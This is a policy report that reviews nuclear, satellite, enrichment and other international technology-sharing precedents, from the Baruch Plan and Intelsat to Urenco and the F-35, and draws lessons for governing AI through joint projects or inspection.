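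So the consultants thought that sharing knowledge and developing the technology jointly went together. International control, in their view, had to rest on "an international community of knowledge". They would have given the most dangerous know-how to a body that had replaced national plants, whereas Bush would eventually have given it to governments that ran their own.

American treatment of Britain shows that sharing could break down even between allies. During the war, Britain had paused its own bomb project and joined the American one as a junior partner, contributing its experts. In 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed an understanding that provided for full collaboration after the war. According to Wu, Truman told the British in April 1946 that he took the commitment to cover only basic science, and refused to help them build production plants. That summer Congress banned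 the exchange of industrial information with any country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Britain built a bomb alone and tested it in 1952. Its scientists had brought home what they learned from the joint project, but Britain had secured no lasting claim to the plants or to later work.

On 19 June 1946 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate to the UN commission, proposed a third approach. Countries would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would work out how to secure compliance. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have disarmed at once in return for other countries' promises. A press report, *Atomic Energy Control*,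 says that when the other delegates asked for details, Gromyko replied that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control. Zaidi and Dafoe note that historians regard the plan as propaganda that Moscow did not expect others to accept. Still, the plan had one attraction for governments protective of their sovereignty, since no outside body would own their mines.

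### Baruch's changes and the end of the talks

Truman had chosen Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because Congress and the public trusted him. Most of Baruch's team came from banking, and Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to continue under him. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority and its research role but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the UN Security Council from vetoing punishments. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of its existing ones until the whole system was working.

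Zaidi and Dafoe point out two further changes. Private industry would keep more of the mining and refining, and the process would begin with a survey of uranium deposits. The survey would require the Soviet Union to reveal secret information before the United States gave up anything comparable, so the United States could then abandon the plan partway through with little loss.

Baruch was right that the consultants had described a warning system and said little about who would respond to a warning. But abolishing the veto would hardly have solved that problem. If a great power seized the plants on its territory, the only serious response would be to threaten war, and countries could do that without a vote. For this reason, Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value. Yet Baruch had made its abolition a central demand, which gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse.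 The Soviet Union expected the other members to outvote it, and the veto was its main protection.

In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the General Assembly in October that the plan was a way to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that others might soon have atomic bombs too. Soviet diplomacy was more flexible in private. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies.

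Stalin probably wanted a better position in the argument more than he wanted an agreement. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported from the meeting on 30 December 1946 that the commission had approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. In June 1947 it proposed that countries keep their own plants and open them to international inspection. The majority did not think this was enough, though it was closer than the American plan to what most countries accepted twenty years later. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan in 1948 by 40 votes to 6. The talks ended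 in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan's failure had more than enough causes. The two governments expected very different things from an agreement, had conflicting interests around the world, and had grown more distrustful of each other since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Baruch's changes made it easier to refuse the plan, but better terms would probably not have saved it. Oppenheimer still thought the Americans shared the blame. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation*, an article from the Los Alamos laboratory (Summerscales, 2026), he complained that they had relied on UN committees when they should have approached Soviet leaders directly.

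The collapse is weak evidence on whether an Atomic Development Authority would have worked, because none was ever set up, but it is better evidence on whether rivals will agree to such a body. The consultants had left the political terms to later negotiators, and one of Wu's main criticisms is that American policy relied too heavily on a technical plan and took too little account of what the Soviet Union needed. Under the American terms, the United States would give up its lead last, and the Soviet government preferred to catch up.

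### Atoms for Peace and the treaty bargain

American policy changed in December 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower proposed what became known as Atoms for Peace. If other countries promised not to make weapons, the United States would help them train scientists and build reactors, which they would own. The 1946 plan had depended on uranium being scarce, but by 1953 prospectors had found far more of it than the consultants had expected, and Summerscales notes that controlling all the mines was no longer workable.

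Eisenhower's programme spread knowledge on a scale nobody had attempted in the 1940s. In August 1955 scientists from more than 70 countries met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. They presented over a thousand papers, and the Americans exhibited a working reactor. Governments released much formerly secret research, including chemical methods for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Engineers can use these methods to recycle fuel for power stations or to obtain plutonium for a bomb.

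The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Eisenhower had imagined it holding a bank of nuclear material contributed by the great powers, but suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly, and the agency became mainly an inspector and adviser. The Soviet Union rejected Atoms for Peace only at first, though Summerscales does not add that qualification. It later joined the negotiations over the agency because it did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear energy worldwide. It then supported India and other developing countries in resisting strict inspection.

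The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned this practice into a general exchange. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In return, every member gained a right to civilian nuclear technology, and those able to help others develop it promised to do so, including by sharing technical knowledge. Countries ran their own plants under inspection, the arrangement that Barnard and colleagues had considered hopeless.

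Inspection has worked better than the consultants feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspection is only part of the reason, because American and Soviet security guarantees, sanctions, and the satellites that let countries watch each other also helped. The consultants' specific fear did come true in Iraq, where the government ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. Inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, and the IAEA then sought wider powers. The system also did not prevent the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands of warheads.

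### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

India is the best-known case against Atoms for Peace. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run on natural uranium. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA did not yet exist, so no international inspectors would check whether it kept that promise. CIRUS started up in 1960 and was well suited to making plutonium. Indian engineers, some of them trained abroad, built a plant nearby to extract it.

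On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. Its government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promise. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The main nuclear exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate tighter controls on their sales.

Under the 1946 plan, the Authority would have owned a reactor like CIRUS, because it could make plutonium in useful amounts. India would have had to seize the reactor or build another illegally, and either act would have been an unmistakable violation. Under the agreement with Canada, the two governments could argue about what "peaceful" meant, which was the kind of dispute about motives that the consultants had wanted to avoid. But India might never have joined the Authority, just as it stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

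France is a less clear example. Summerscales lists it with India and Pakistan as countries that received peaceful help and later built weapons, but France had decided to build reactors that would make plutonium in 1952, a year before Eisenhower's speech.

A few cases cannot show whether civilian nuclear help generally makes weapons more likely, so political scientists have turned to statistics. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. It finds that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. In the simplest comparison, countries with at least one agreement were several times as likely to start a programme as countries with none. Even help that most people thought harmless,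 such as training scientists, was associated with a higher risk. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help makes a bomb cheaper and quicker to build, which tempts leaders who would otherwise have decided against it.

Fewer than twenty countries started weapons programmes in those decades, and most countries that signed agreements never did. The risk can therefore multiply several times and remain small. With so few cases, the estimate of this effect can also shift if a researcher classifies one or two of them differently.

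Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor challenged Fuhrmann in the same journal in 2010. They argued that cause and effect might run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help. They also doubted that all kinds of help were equally dangerous. Kroenig's research had traced the spread of weapons to a narrow class of sensitive assistance: bomb designs, large amounts of bomb material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Fuhrmann defended his findings in a reply.

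Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons than countries without them. He accepts that such programmes increase a country's technical ability to build them, but he argues that they also attract foreign attention, making other governments more likely to notice a weapons effort. A country that relies on imported fuel and equipment also has more to lose from sanctions.

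Miller and Fuhrmann disagree partly because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, including modest ones that never led to a power station, whereas Miller looked at countries with energy programmes. Training and a research reactor give a country skills without making it very dependent on its suppliers, while a country with power stations gains skills but needs its suppliers for decades. Both findings could therefore be correct. If so, the safest kind of sharing leaves the recipient dependent on continued supply and exposed to outside scrutiny. Sharing extraction and enrichment technology has the opposite effect, because it lets a country make its own bomb material. This is one reason some countries later chose to own enrichment plants jointly.

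### How AI differs

The first difference is that governments owned the nuclear industry from the start. The United States could offer its plants to an international authority because they were already government property. No government could offer frontier AI models in the same way, because companies own them. Those companies would also keep developing them even if governments stopped funding research.

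AI also has no equivalent of uranium ore. Because uranium had so few uses in 1946, an unauthorised mine would have been strong evidence of bad intentions. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute. Advanced chips are hard to make, but thousands of organisations use them lawfully every day, so owning a data centre is not evidence of bad intentions. Governments could try to create a similar warning sign by banning unauthorised training runs above a certain size, but they would have to keep lowering the limit as developers learned to get the same ability from less compute. Anyone who obtains a finished model's weights can also make more copies of them, which is impossible with seized plutonium.

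Zaidi and Dafoe expect verification to be harder for AI than for nuclear technology. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from far away, and nuclear plants have distinctive equipment and materials. But a data centre may train a medical model one week and a military one the next with no visible change. Proposals for an AI version of the IAEA have to address this problem.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how its military value grows. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, additional warheads add little to its security. The United States and the Soviet Union could consider limits at that point, although they built far beyond it first. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau like this in AI. If each improvement continues to bring a military advantage, the leading country has less reason to stop, and its rivals have more reason to doubt a promise to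 share. There may be a plateau that nobody has recognised, just as few people in 1946 foresaw how mutual deterrence would work.

Some of the differences make agreement on AI easier. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that today's great powers have more in common, and know more about each other, than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946. Much AI research is public, so negotiators would not have to declassify the basic science first. But everyone in the 1946 talks knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and no AI disaster has affected public opinion as much.

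The consultants argued that inspectors should do research, and this applies at least as well to AI as it did to atomic energy, because AI methods change within months. It is less clear that inspectors must also own what they inspect. Britain's AI Security Institute could test Claude Mythos Preview without having built it, although testing one finished model is much easier than discovering a secret project.

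The AI counterpart of denaturing is the training developers use to make models refuse dangerous requests. But anyone with a model's weights can often remove that training at little cost, much more easily than any country could have purified denatured uranium. Sharing the weights may therefore be unsafe even when offering the model over a network is reasonably safe.

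## What happened when states built and ran dual-use technology together?

Groups of governments have jointly built communications satellites, enrichment plants, a space station and a fighter aircraft, though no government has ever handed its uranium mines to an international authority. The members of each project had to agree on who would make decisions, who would learn how the technology worked, and who could use it for military purposes. Their answers differed widely, but in most projects they shared the product more freely than the know-how.

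### Why the United States shared its satellites

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites. The United States could have built such a system alone. It had launched the first communications satellite in 1958, and in the early 1960s no other Western country had a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to create the system with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any international agreement existed.

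The research organisation Forethought has studied Intelsat as a possible model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) finds that allies had put no substantial pressure on the United States to share. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race after the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit in April 1961, and the United States led in communications satellites. His government also wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and to win them away from their former colonial rulers.

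It also disliked the likely alternative, a private monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T. AT&T was developing medium-altitude satellites. These move across the sky, so a global system needs many of them, as well as expensive ground stations to track them. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve anyone else. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. The Defense Department preferred them too. It wanted portable ground stations and planned to use the civilian network for everything except classified messages.

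Sharing was therefore a way for the US government to get the satellite system it wanted. In any case, it needed other countries to build or allow ground stations and to agree to reserve radio frequencies for space. A satellite network, like the internet's open standards, gains value as more countries connect to it, so its owner has a reason to invite others in that the owner of a powerful AI model lacks.

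The negotiations took only two years. The Americans kept them out of the United Nations because they feared the Soviet Union would cause delays there and developing countries would ask for one vote each. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they did not have the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. To balance them, the United States insisted on inviting Canada, Japan and Australia. The interim agreement favoured the Americans, but the Europeans accepted it because it came with a promise to renegotiate, and they expected to have caught up somewhat by then.

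### One vote under the 1964 rules

Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), each member paid a fixed share of the costs and held the same share of the satellites and votes. The negotiators based these shares on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States received 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2%. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the shares listed in the agreement add up to 100% only if it was 61.0%.

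Countries that joined later could together hold at most 17%, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore not fall below 83% of 61.0%, or about 50.6%.

Routine matters needed only a simple majority of votes cast, so the United States could decide them alone as long as members with another 8.5% of the votes attended. Fourteen kinds of decision, including those on the type of satellite, the main budgets, launches and large contracts, needed wider support. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 points, which meant 73.5% with the United States at 61.0%.

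COMSAT, which managed the system, needed the approval of Intelsat's governing committee for any contract above $500,000. For certain decisions about the early satellites, such as ordering one, the required margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 if the committee had not given its approval after 60 days. This lowered the threshold from 73.5% to 69.5% of the vote.

| Members in favour | Share of votes | Enough at first (73.5%)? | Enough after 60 days (69.5%)? |
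|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0% | No | No |
| United States and Britain | 69.4% | No | No |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5% | No | Yes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0% | No | No |

At first the Americans needed at least some European votes. After 60 days they needed only an additional 8.5%, which was the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. Britain, with 8.4%, could not quite supply enough on its own. The Europeans could therefore delay the early satellites but not stop them.

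The rules protected the American veto permanently, but they protected Europe's influence only while there were few other members. If newcomers had held their full 17%, the United States could have got the extra 12.5 points it needed from them, without European support. According to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously in practice. The rules may still have mattered, because members who could predict the result of a vote had good reason to settle beforehand.

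### What members learned, and what armies did

COMSAT contracted out the development of the satellites to companies. It had to look for the best equipment at the best price, and it had to spread contracts among members in proportion to their shares only when bids were comparable. This rule suited American firms, which had the most experience. It also spared Intelsat a common problem in joint projects, where each government demands work for its own industry whatever the cost.

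Under the Intelsat agreement, members could use inventions made under Intelsat contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system. This is narrower than the free access to all inventions and technical data that Forethought lists among the benefits of membership. The agreement also excluded everything to do with launchers, since a rocket that lifts a satellite can also carry a warhead. The negotiators could leave out this most dangerous knowledge because Intelsat could buy launches without its members knowing how to build rockets.

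Buying launches, however, let the seller restrict how a satellite was used. The United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and West German communications satellite, only if the two countries did not use it commercially in competition with Intelsat. This strengthened the French case for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

Intelsat's first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the system covered the world, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Meanwhile, armed forces set up their own systems. The United States began launching a military network in 1966, and Britain followed in 1969 with Skynet, which American companies built. Intelsat's permanent agreement explicitly left members free to run separate satellites for national security. American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military programmes. The joint system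 did not limit or replace military satellites. After Intelsat became a private company, it leased capacity to American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The United States kept its promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. COMSAT gave up management by 1979, and each member received one vote in a new assembly, although votes weighted by use continued elsewhere in the organisation. Members could also set up regional systems more easily. This is a rare case of a leading state accepting a smaller say in a strategically important technology. But the United States had already made the choice it cared about most, the geostationary design, and other states were catching up. The stakes were also lower than in AI. Forethought cites estimates of $23 billion for today's satellite communications market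 and more than $600 billion for AI.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1968 proposed a rival, Intersputnik, which gave each member one vote but remained small. Most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, so Moscow needed a global network less. Intelsat is therefore evidence about cooperation among allies and the non-aligned countries that joined them, but not about whether the two main rivals could have run a satellite system together.

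Competition eventually undid Intelsat as a joint state venture. Domestic satellites appeared in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable in 1988. Intelsat had to lower its prices in rich countries to keep customers there, and because its rules forbade price discrimination, it had to lower them in poor countries too. After the Cold War, the United States no longer needed satellites to win other countries' support. Governments privatised Intelsat in 2001.

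### Urenco and the designs that escaped

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany chose a more equal arrangement for uranium enrichment. Each had been working on the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that throws the heavier form of uranium outwards, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. In March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). The treaty led to Urenco, which still enriches uranium for power stations.

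Under the treaty, each country could take an equal share in the joint companies. A Joint Committee of the three governments supervised the companies and had to decide unanimously, so any one of them could block an export, a licence or a new site. The three also agreed not to use centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A government that wanted to start a new research programme for commercial purposes first had to offer it to the joint companies, which had four months to accept. Intelsat's members had made no comparable promise to pool their research.

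Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, undid much of the secrecy this depended on. From 1972 to 1975 he worked for FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that developed centrifuge technology for the Dutch. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo helping to translate German centrifuge designs. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and was soon running the project to build a similar plant there.

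The Dutch radio programme Argos (2004) obtained a secret government inquiry from July 1979 whose investigators concluded that Khan could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges, possibly including drawings of the 4M, then the most modern machine. For years people had assumed that he took outdated designs. Pakistan used the stolen technology to make bomb material. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*, inspectors later found centrifuges in Iran and Libya that were based on Urenco's designs.

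The Treaty of Almelo required a government that suspected a leak of joint secrets to tell its partners without delay. In January 1980 the British member of parliament Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had waited four years (Hansard, 1980). Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, did not dispute the figure. She replied that a Dutch report examined how far Dutch officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities, but that she could not discuss its findings because she had received it in confidence. By then the Joint Committee had agreed to monitor security more closely and to require regular reports from all three countries (Hansard, 1979).

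It is unclear how much joint development was to blame for Khan's theft. He could have stolen from a purely Dutch programme too, and Soviet spies had learned a great deal from the American bomb project despite its much stricter secrecy. But the partnership had put German designs within reach of an employee of a Dutch subcontractor, and Britain had to rely on Dutch officials to notice and report the theft. The centrifuge might also have spread without Khan, in which case the theft mainly saved Pakistan time. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an American contractor's finding that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly.

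### Selling the machine without the design

Urenco's owners later found a way to let others use centrifuges without teaching them to make the machines. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes the plants as "black boxes". A separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), holds the classified know-how and makes the centrifuges. Urenco and the French nuclear company Areva, now Orano, each own half of ETC, but they run the centrifuges without access to the technology inside.

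France joined this arrangement through the Treaty of Cardiff, signed in 2005. A committee of the four governments protects the know-how, and private shareholders have no seat on it. The separation allowed Urenco to open a plant in New Mexico in 2010, which Urenco says is now the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States. The United States once dominated the Western enrichment market, but its domestic commercial supply now relies on European machines whose design it does not control.

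This is shared access on an industrial scale, and it has worked commercially. Hibbs and Rengifo put Urenco's share of the world enrichment market at nearly 30% in 2012, and the company reported orders worth €27.3 billion in the *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026). Customers accepted the arrangement partly because a plant in their own country keeps running even if relations with the supplier worsen, at least until it needs new centrifuges.

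Even with black-box centrifuges, ETC gave limited classified information to a small number of American regulators and on-site assembly workers, under formal agreements. The regulators had to know something about the centrifuges before they could judge the plant safe, and the workers had to know something to assemble them. AI suppliers would face the same difficulty, because a government that adopts a foreign model for its hospitals or army will want to examine it, and a more thorough examination may reveal more about how the model works.

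The supplying governments also restricted what the United States could do with their technology. A 2011 treaty covering later American plants, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology* (2012), allowed the United States to use the plants only for peaceful, non-explosive purposes and to send the technology back only to the countries that had supplied it. Areva never built the plant it was planning at the time, but the United States, a nuclear-armed superpower, had still accepted the suppliers' conditions to get machines it wanted.

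The partners had set looser limits for themselves. On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help restore production of reactor fuel for defence purposes, meaning submarine fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains why the Treaty of Almelo probably allows this. The treaty forbids the joint companies to make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons but does not mention submarines. It also forbids the partners to help states without nuclear weapons acquire them, but this does not cover Britain, which already had them. A separate, non-commercial British plant would fall outside most of the other restrictions.

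Britain's partners could still block the supply of centrifuges through their votes in ETC. But the Dutch foreign minister told parliament that when Urenco began, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for national defence, and that the project would contribute to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. Germany had made no public statement by July. France was unlikely to object, since its plant already uses ETC's centrifuges to enrich uranium for naval reactors.

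British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, so the new plant would make material that could also be used in bombs. The British government had promised in the UK Parliament's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024) to respect its 1995 moratorium on producing such material for weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials points out that the government would now have to find a way to prove it is keeping that promise. A partnership that three governments founded to fuel power stations may thus serve a military programme more than fifty years later without anyone breaking the treaty. Negotiators who want a joint AI project to stay civilian would have to decide whether to exclude only weapons or also the logistics, intelligence analysis and software that armed forces depend on.

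### Three rules on military use

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has the strictest rule against military work. Its convention, which took effect in 1954, provides that the organization "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". CERN must also publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, each member state has one vote in CERN's council, which usually decides by simple majority.

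The duty to publish makes it harder to hide weapons work in the laboratory and gives outsiders the same knowledge as members, but it does not control what people do with that knowledge. Armed forces use the World Wide Web, which began at CERN, as freely as everyone else. Britain and France, both founding members, built nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. CERN's founders could accept openness because they had chosen a subject with few direct military uses and had left reactors out of their plans. An AI laboratory that published everything would give any army with enough chips the means to repeat its work.

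The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries agreed in 1998 to use the International Space Station for peaceful purposes, but each partner decides whether a proposed use of the modules it supplies is peaceful. The Pentagon had insisted in the 1980s on keeping the option to do national security research in the American part. Subject to their own export laws, partners exchange the data they need to fit their modules together and run them safely, but they do not have to teach one another how to build them.

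The station is also the best example of joint operation by former enemies. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers in civilian work so they would not sell their skills elsewhere. The two sides came to depend on each other. For most of the station's life, Russian spacecraft and modules have done much to keep it in orbit, while American solar panels have supplied power to the Russian section. Crews kept working together after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But the partnership did not prevent the invasion, and it never included China. A 2011 US law largely prevents NASA from working with China, which began building its own station in 2021.

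The F-35 was designed as a fighter aircraft, so the programme needed no rule against military use. The United States led it and paid most of the development costs. Eight allies joined at three levels, depending on how much they contributed. Britain, which contributed about $2 billion, was the only partner at the top level. Italy and the Netherlands were at the second, and Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark, which paid much less, were at the third. The partners' companies could compete for work, and their governments had some influence over requirements. Yet American officials said in 2009 that no partner, including Britain, would receive the aircraft's source code. Partners also relied on laboratories in the United States for some of the data that the aircraft uses to recognise threats.

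In July 2019, the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the F-35 programme, days after Turkey took delivery of a Russian air defence system, the S-400. American officials feared that the system's radar would help Russia learn how to detect the F-35. Turkey said it had already spent about $1.4 billion on the programme, and its companies made more than 900 parts for the aircraft. Turkey lost the roughly 100 fighters it had planned to buy, and the Pentagon expected to spend at least $500 million on finding other suppliers. Turkey's role as a supplier made its removal more expensive but did not prevent it, because the United States held the design, the software and the finished aircraft.

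The expulsion was still reasonable from the American point of view, because a military project has to be able to exclude a member that may expose its secrets. The other partners went along with it. A smaller state that joins an AI project on similar terms should expect the same treatment if it falls out with the leading state. It would be better protected if it had a working copy of the model and engineers who could maintain it.

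### How much of this applies to AI

Most of these projects began with a fairly clear idea of the product, such as a communications satellite or an enrichment plant, and the physics was well understood. Members could therefore divide the costs and write down in advance what each would receive. CERN's research was open-ended, but its results had little immediate commercial or military value for members to compete over. An AI project would combine open-ended research with very high commercial and military stakes. Its members might discover during the work that they had built a powerful tool for cyberattacks, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and would then have to agree on who could use it.

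Intelsat and the F-35 also depended on a single country that paid the most and could make decisions when others disagreed. Urenco is the main exception, with three equal partners, each with a veto. But it helped that Urenco had so few members, and that all were allies with their own centrifuge programmes. An AI project among mid-sized economies might have ten or more members, few of them with a frontier developer.

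Successful projects are also easier to study than failed ones, because they leave behind organisations, treaties and customers. Europe's first joint rocket, Europa, is much less famous than Ariane. In the 1960s Britain built Europa's first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, without a strong central authority. It never put a satellite into orbit, and governments cancelled it in 1973. Ariane succeeded with France firmly in the lead. The United States and West Germany began designing a common tank, the MBT-70, in 1963, but costs rose, the two armies wanted different things, and each country eventually built its own.

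Partners can also fail to receive what they paid for. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a French-led uranium enrichment company, and lent a billion dollars towards its plant. Iran and France fell out after Iran's 1979 revolution. Iran had a legal claim through its stake, but the plant was in France, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from it. Iranian officials have cited the experience ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

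Urenco's black boxes may be the most useful precedent for AI, although they suit some parts of the technology better than others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between chips, physical objects that a supplier can withhold, and data, algorithms and trained models, which people can easily copy. A customer who opens a centrifuge still has to learn how to manufacture thousands more, while one who extracts a model's weights has nothing left to manufacture. The supplier of a model therefore has to either keep the weights on its own computers, which means it could suddenly cut the customer off, or find a way to lock them inside hardware on the customer's premises.

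Chips are a closer match for centrifuges, because a country can run an advanced chip for years without learning how to make one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, but only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain. Allies that control those steps could supply chips on agreed conditions, as Urenco's governments supply centrifuges, without building models together. Checking how customers used the chips would be harder than it is with centrifuges, though.

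## Could inspection keep AI peaceful without joint development?

Under arms control, each state would develop its own AI, agree to limits on what it builds or how it uses it, and let the others check that it complies. Most countries have run their nuclear plants under inspection since the 1970s, although the American consultants of 1946 thought that inspection alone could not work for atomic energy.

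In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a theory of why states manage to limit some dual-use technologies but not others. It centres on how much inspectors need to see and how much they learn beyond what they were sent to check. Hickey applied the theory to AI a year later.

### Detection and disclosure

Vaynman and Volpe look at two properties of a technology, distinguishability and integration, to explain why states have limited warships but not drones. Dual use alone cannot explain the difference, because almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart.

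The distinguishability of a technology's military and civilian versions can be judged by four things: whether they look different, whether factories make them differently, whether armed forces deploy them in ways that outsiders can recognise, and how quickly an owner could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. When the two versions are hard to tell apart, a state can cheat by passing off military versions as civilian, and its rivals need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect it.

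Integration determines what else those inspections reveal. It is high when a technology has many uses and costs little enough to spread. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a treaty limiting armed drones. Inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories to check that they were not secretly making armed models. There they might find a weakness that the army's unarmed drones share, or work out how many drones the country could build in a war and which factories to bomb. They might also copy a valuable commercial power system. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments worry most about military secrets and next about economic ones.

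If a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart but it is confined to a few plants, a government can often let inspectors into those plants without exposing much else. If the technology is everywhere but its military uses are easy to recognise, rivals can often watch it from outside. When the uses are very hard to tell apart and the technology is very widespread, any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating reveals more than a government will tolerate. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

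| | Few uses, so inspections reveal little else | Many uses, so inspections reveal a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles to agreement (2 cases, including long-range missiles from 1970) | Disclosure problem, usually manageable (16 cases, including warships and aircraft) |
| Hard to distinguish | Detection problem, often manageable (6 cases, including nuclear technology) | Dead zone (5 cases, including space technology from 1970) |

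### The record of 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on every technology they could identify that states used as a weapon or to carry one in the modern era. They checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. The list contains 24 technologies but 29 cases, because some technologies changed over time.

Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the Soviet missile force, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s both countries were putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and the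 United States stopped demanding inspections. The two governments agreed limits on missiles in 1972 and 1979.

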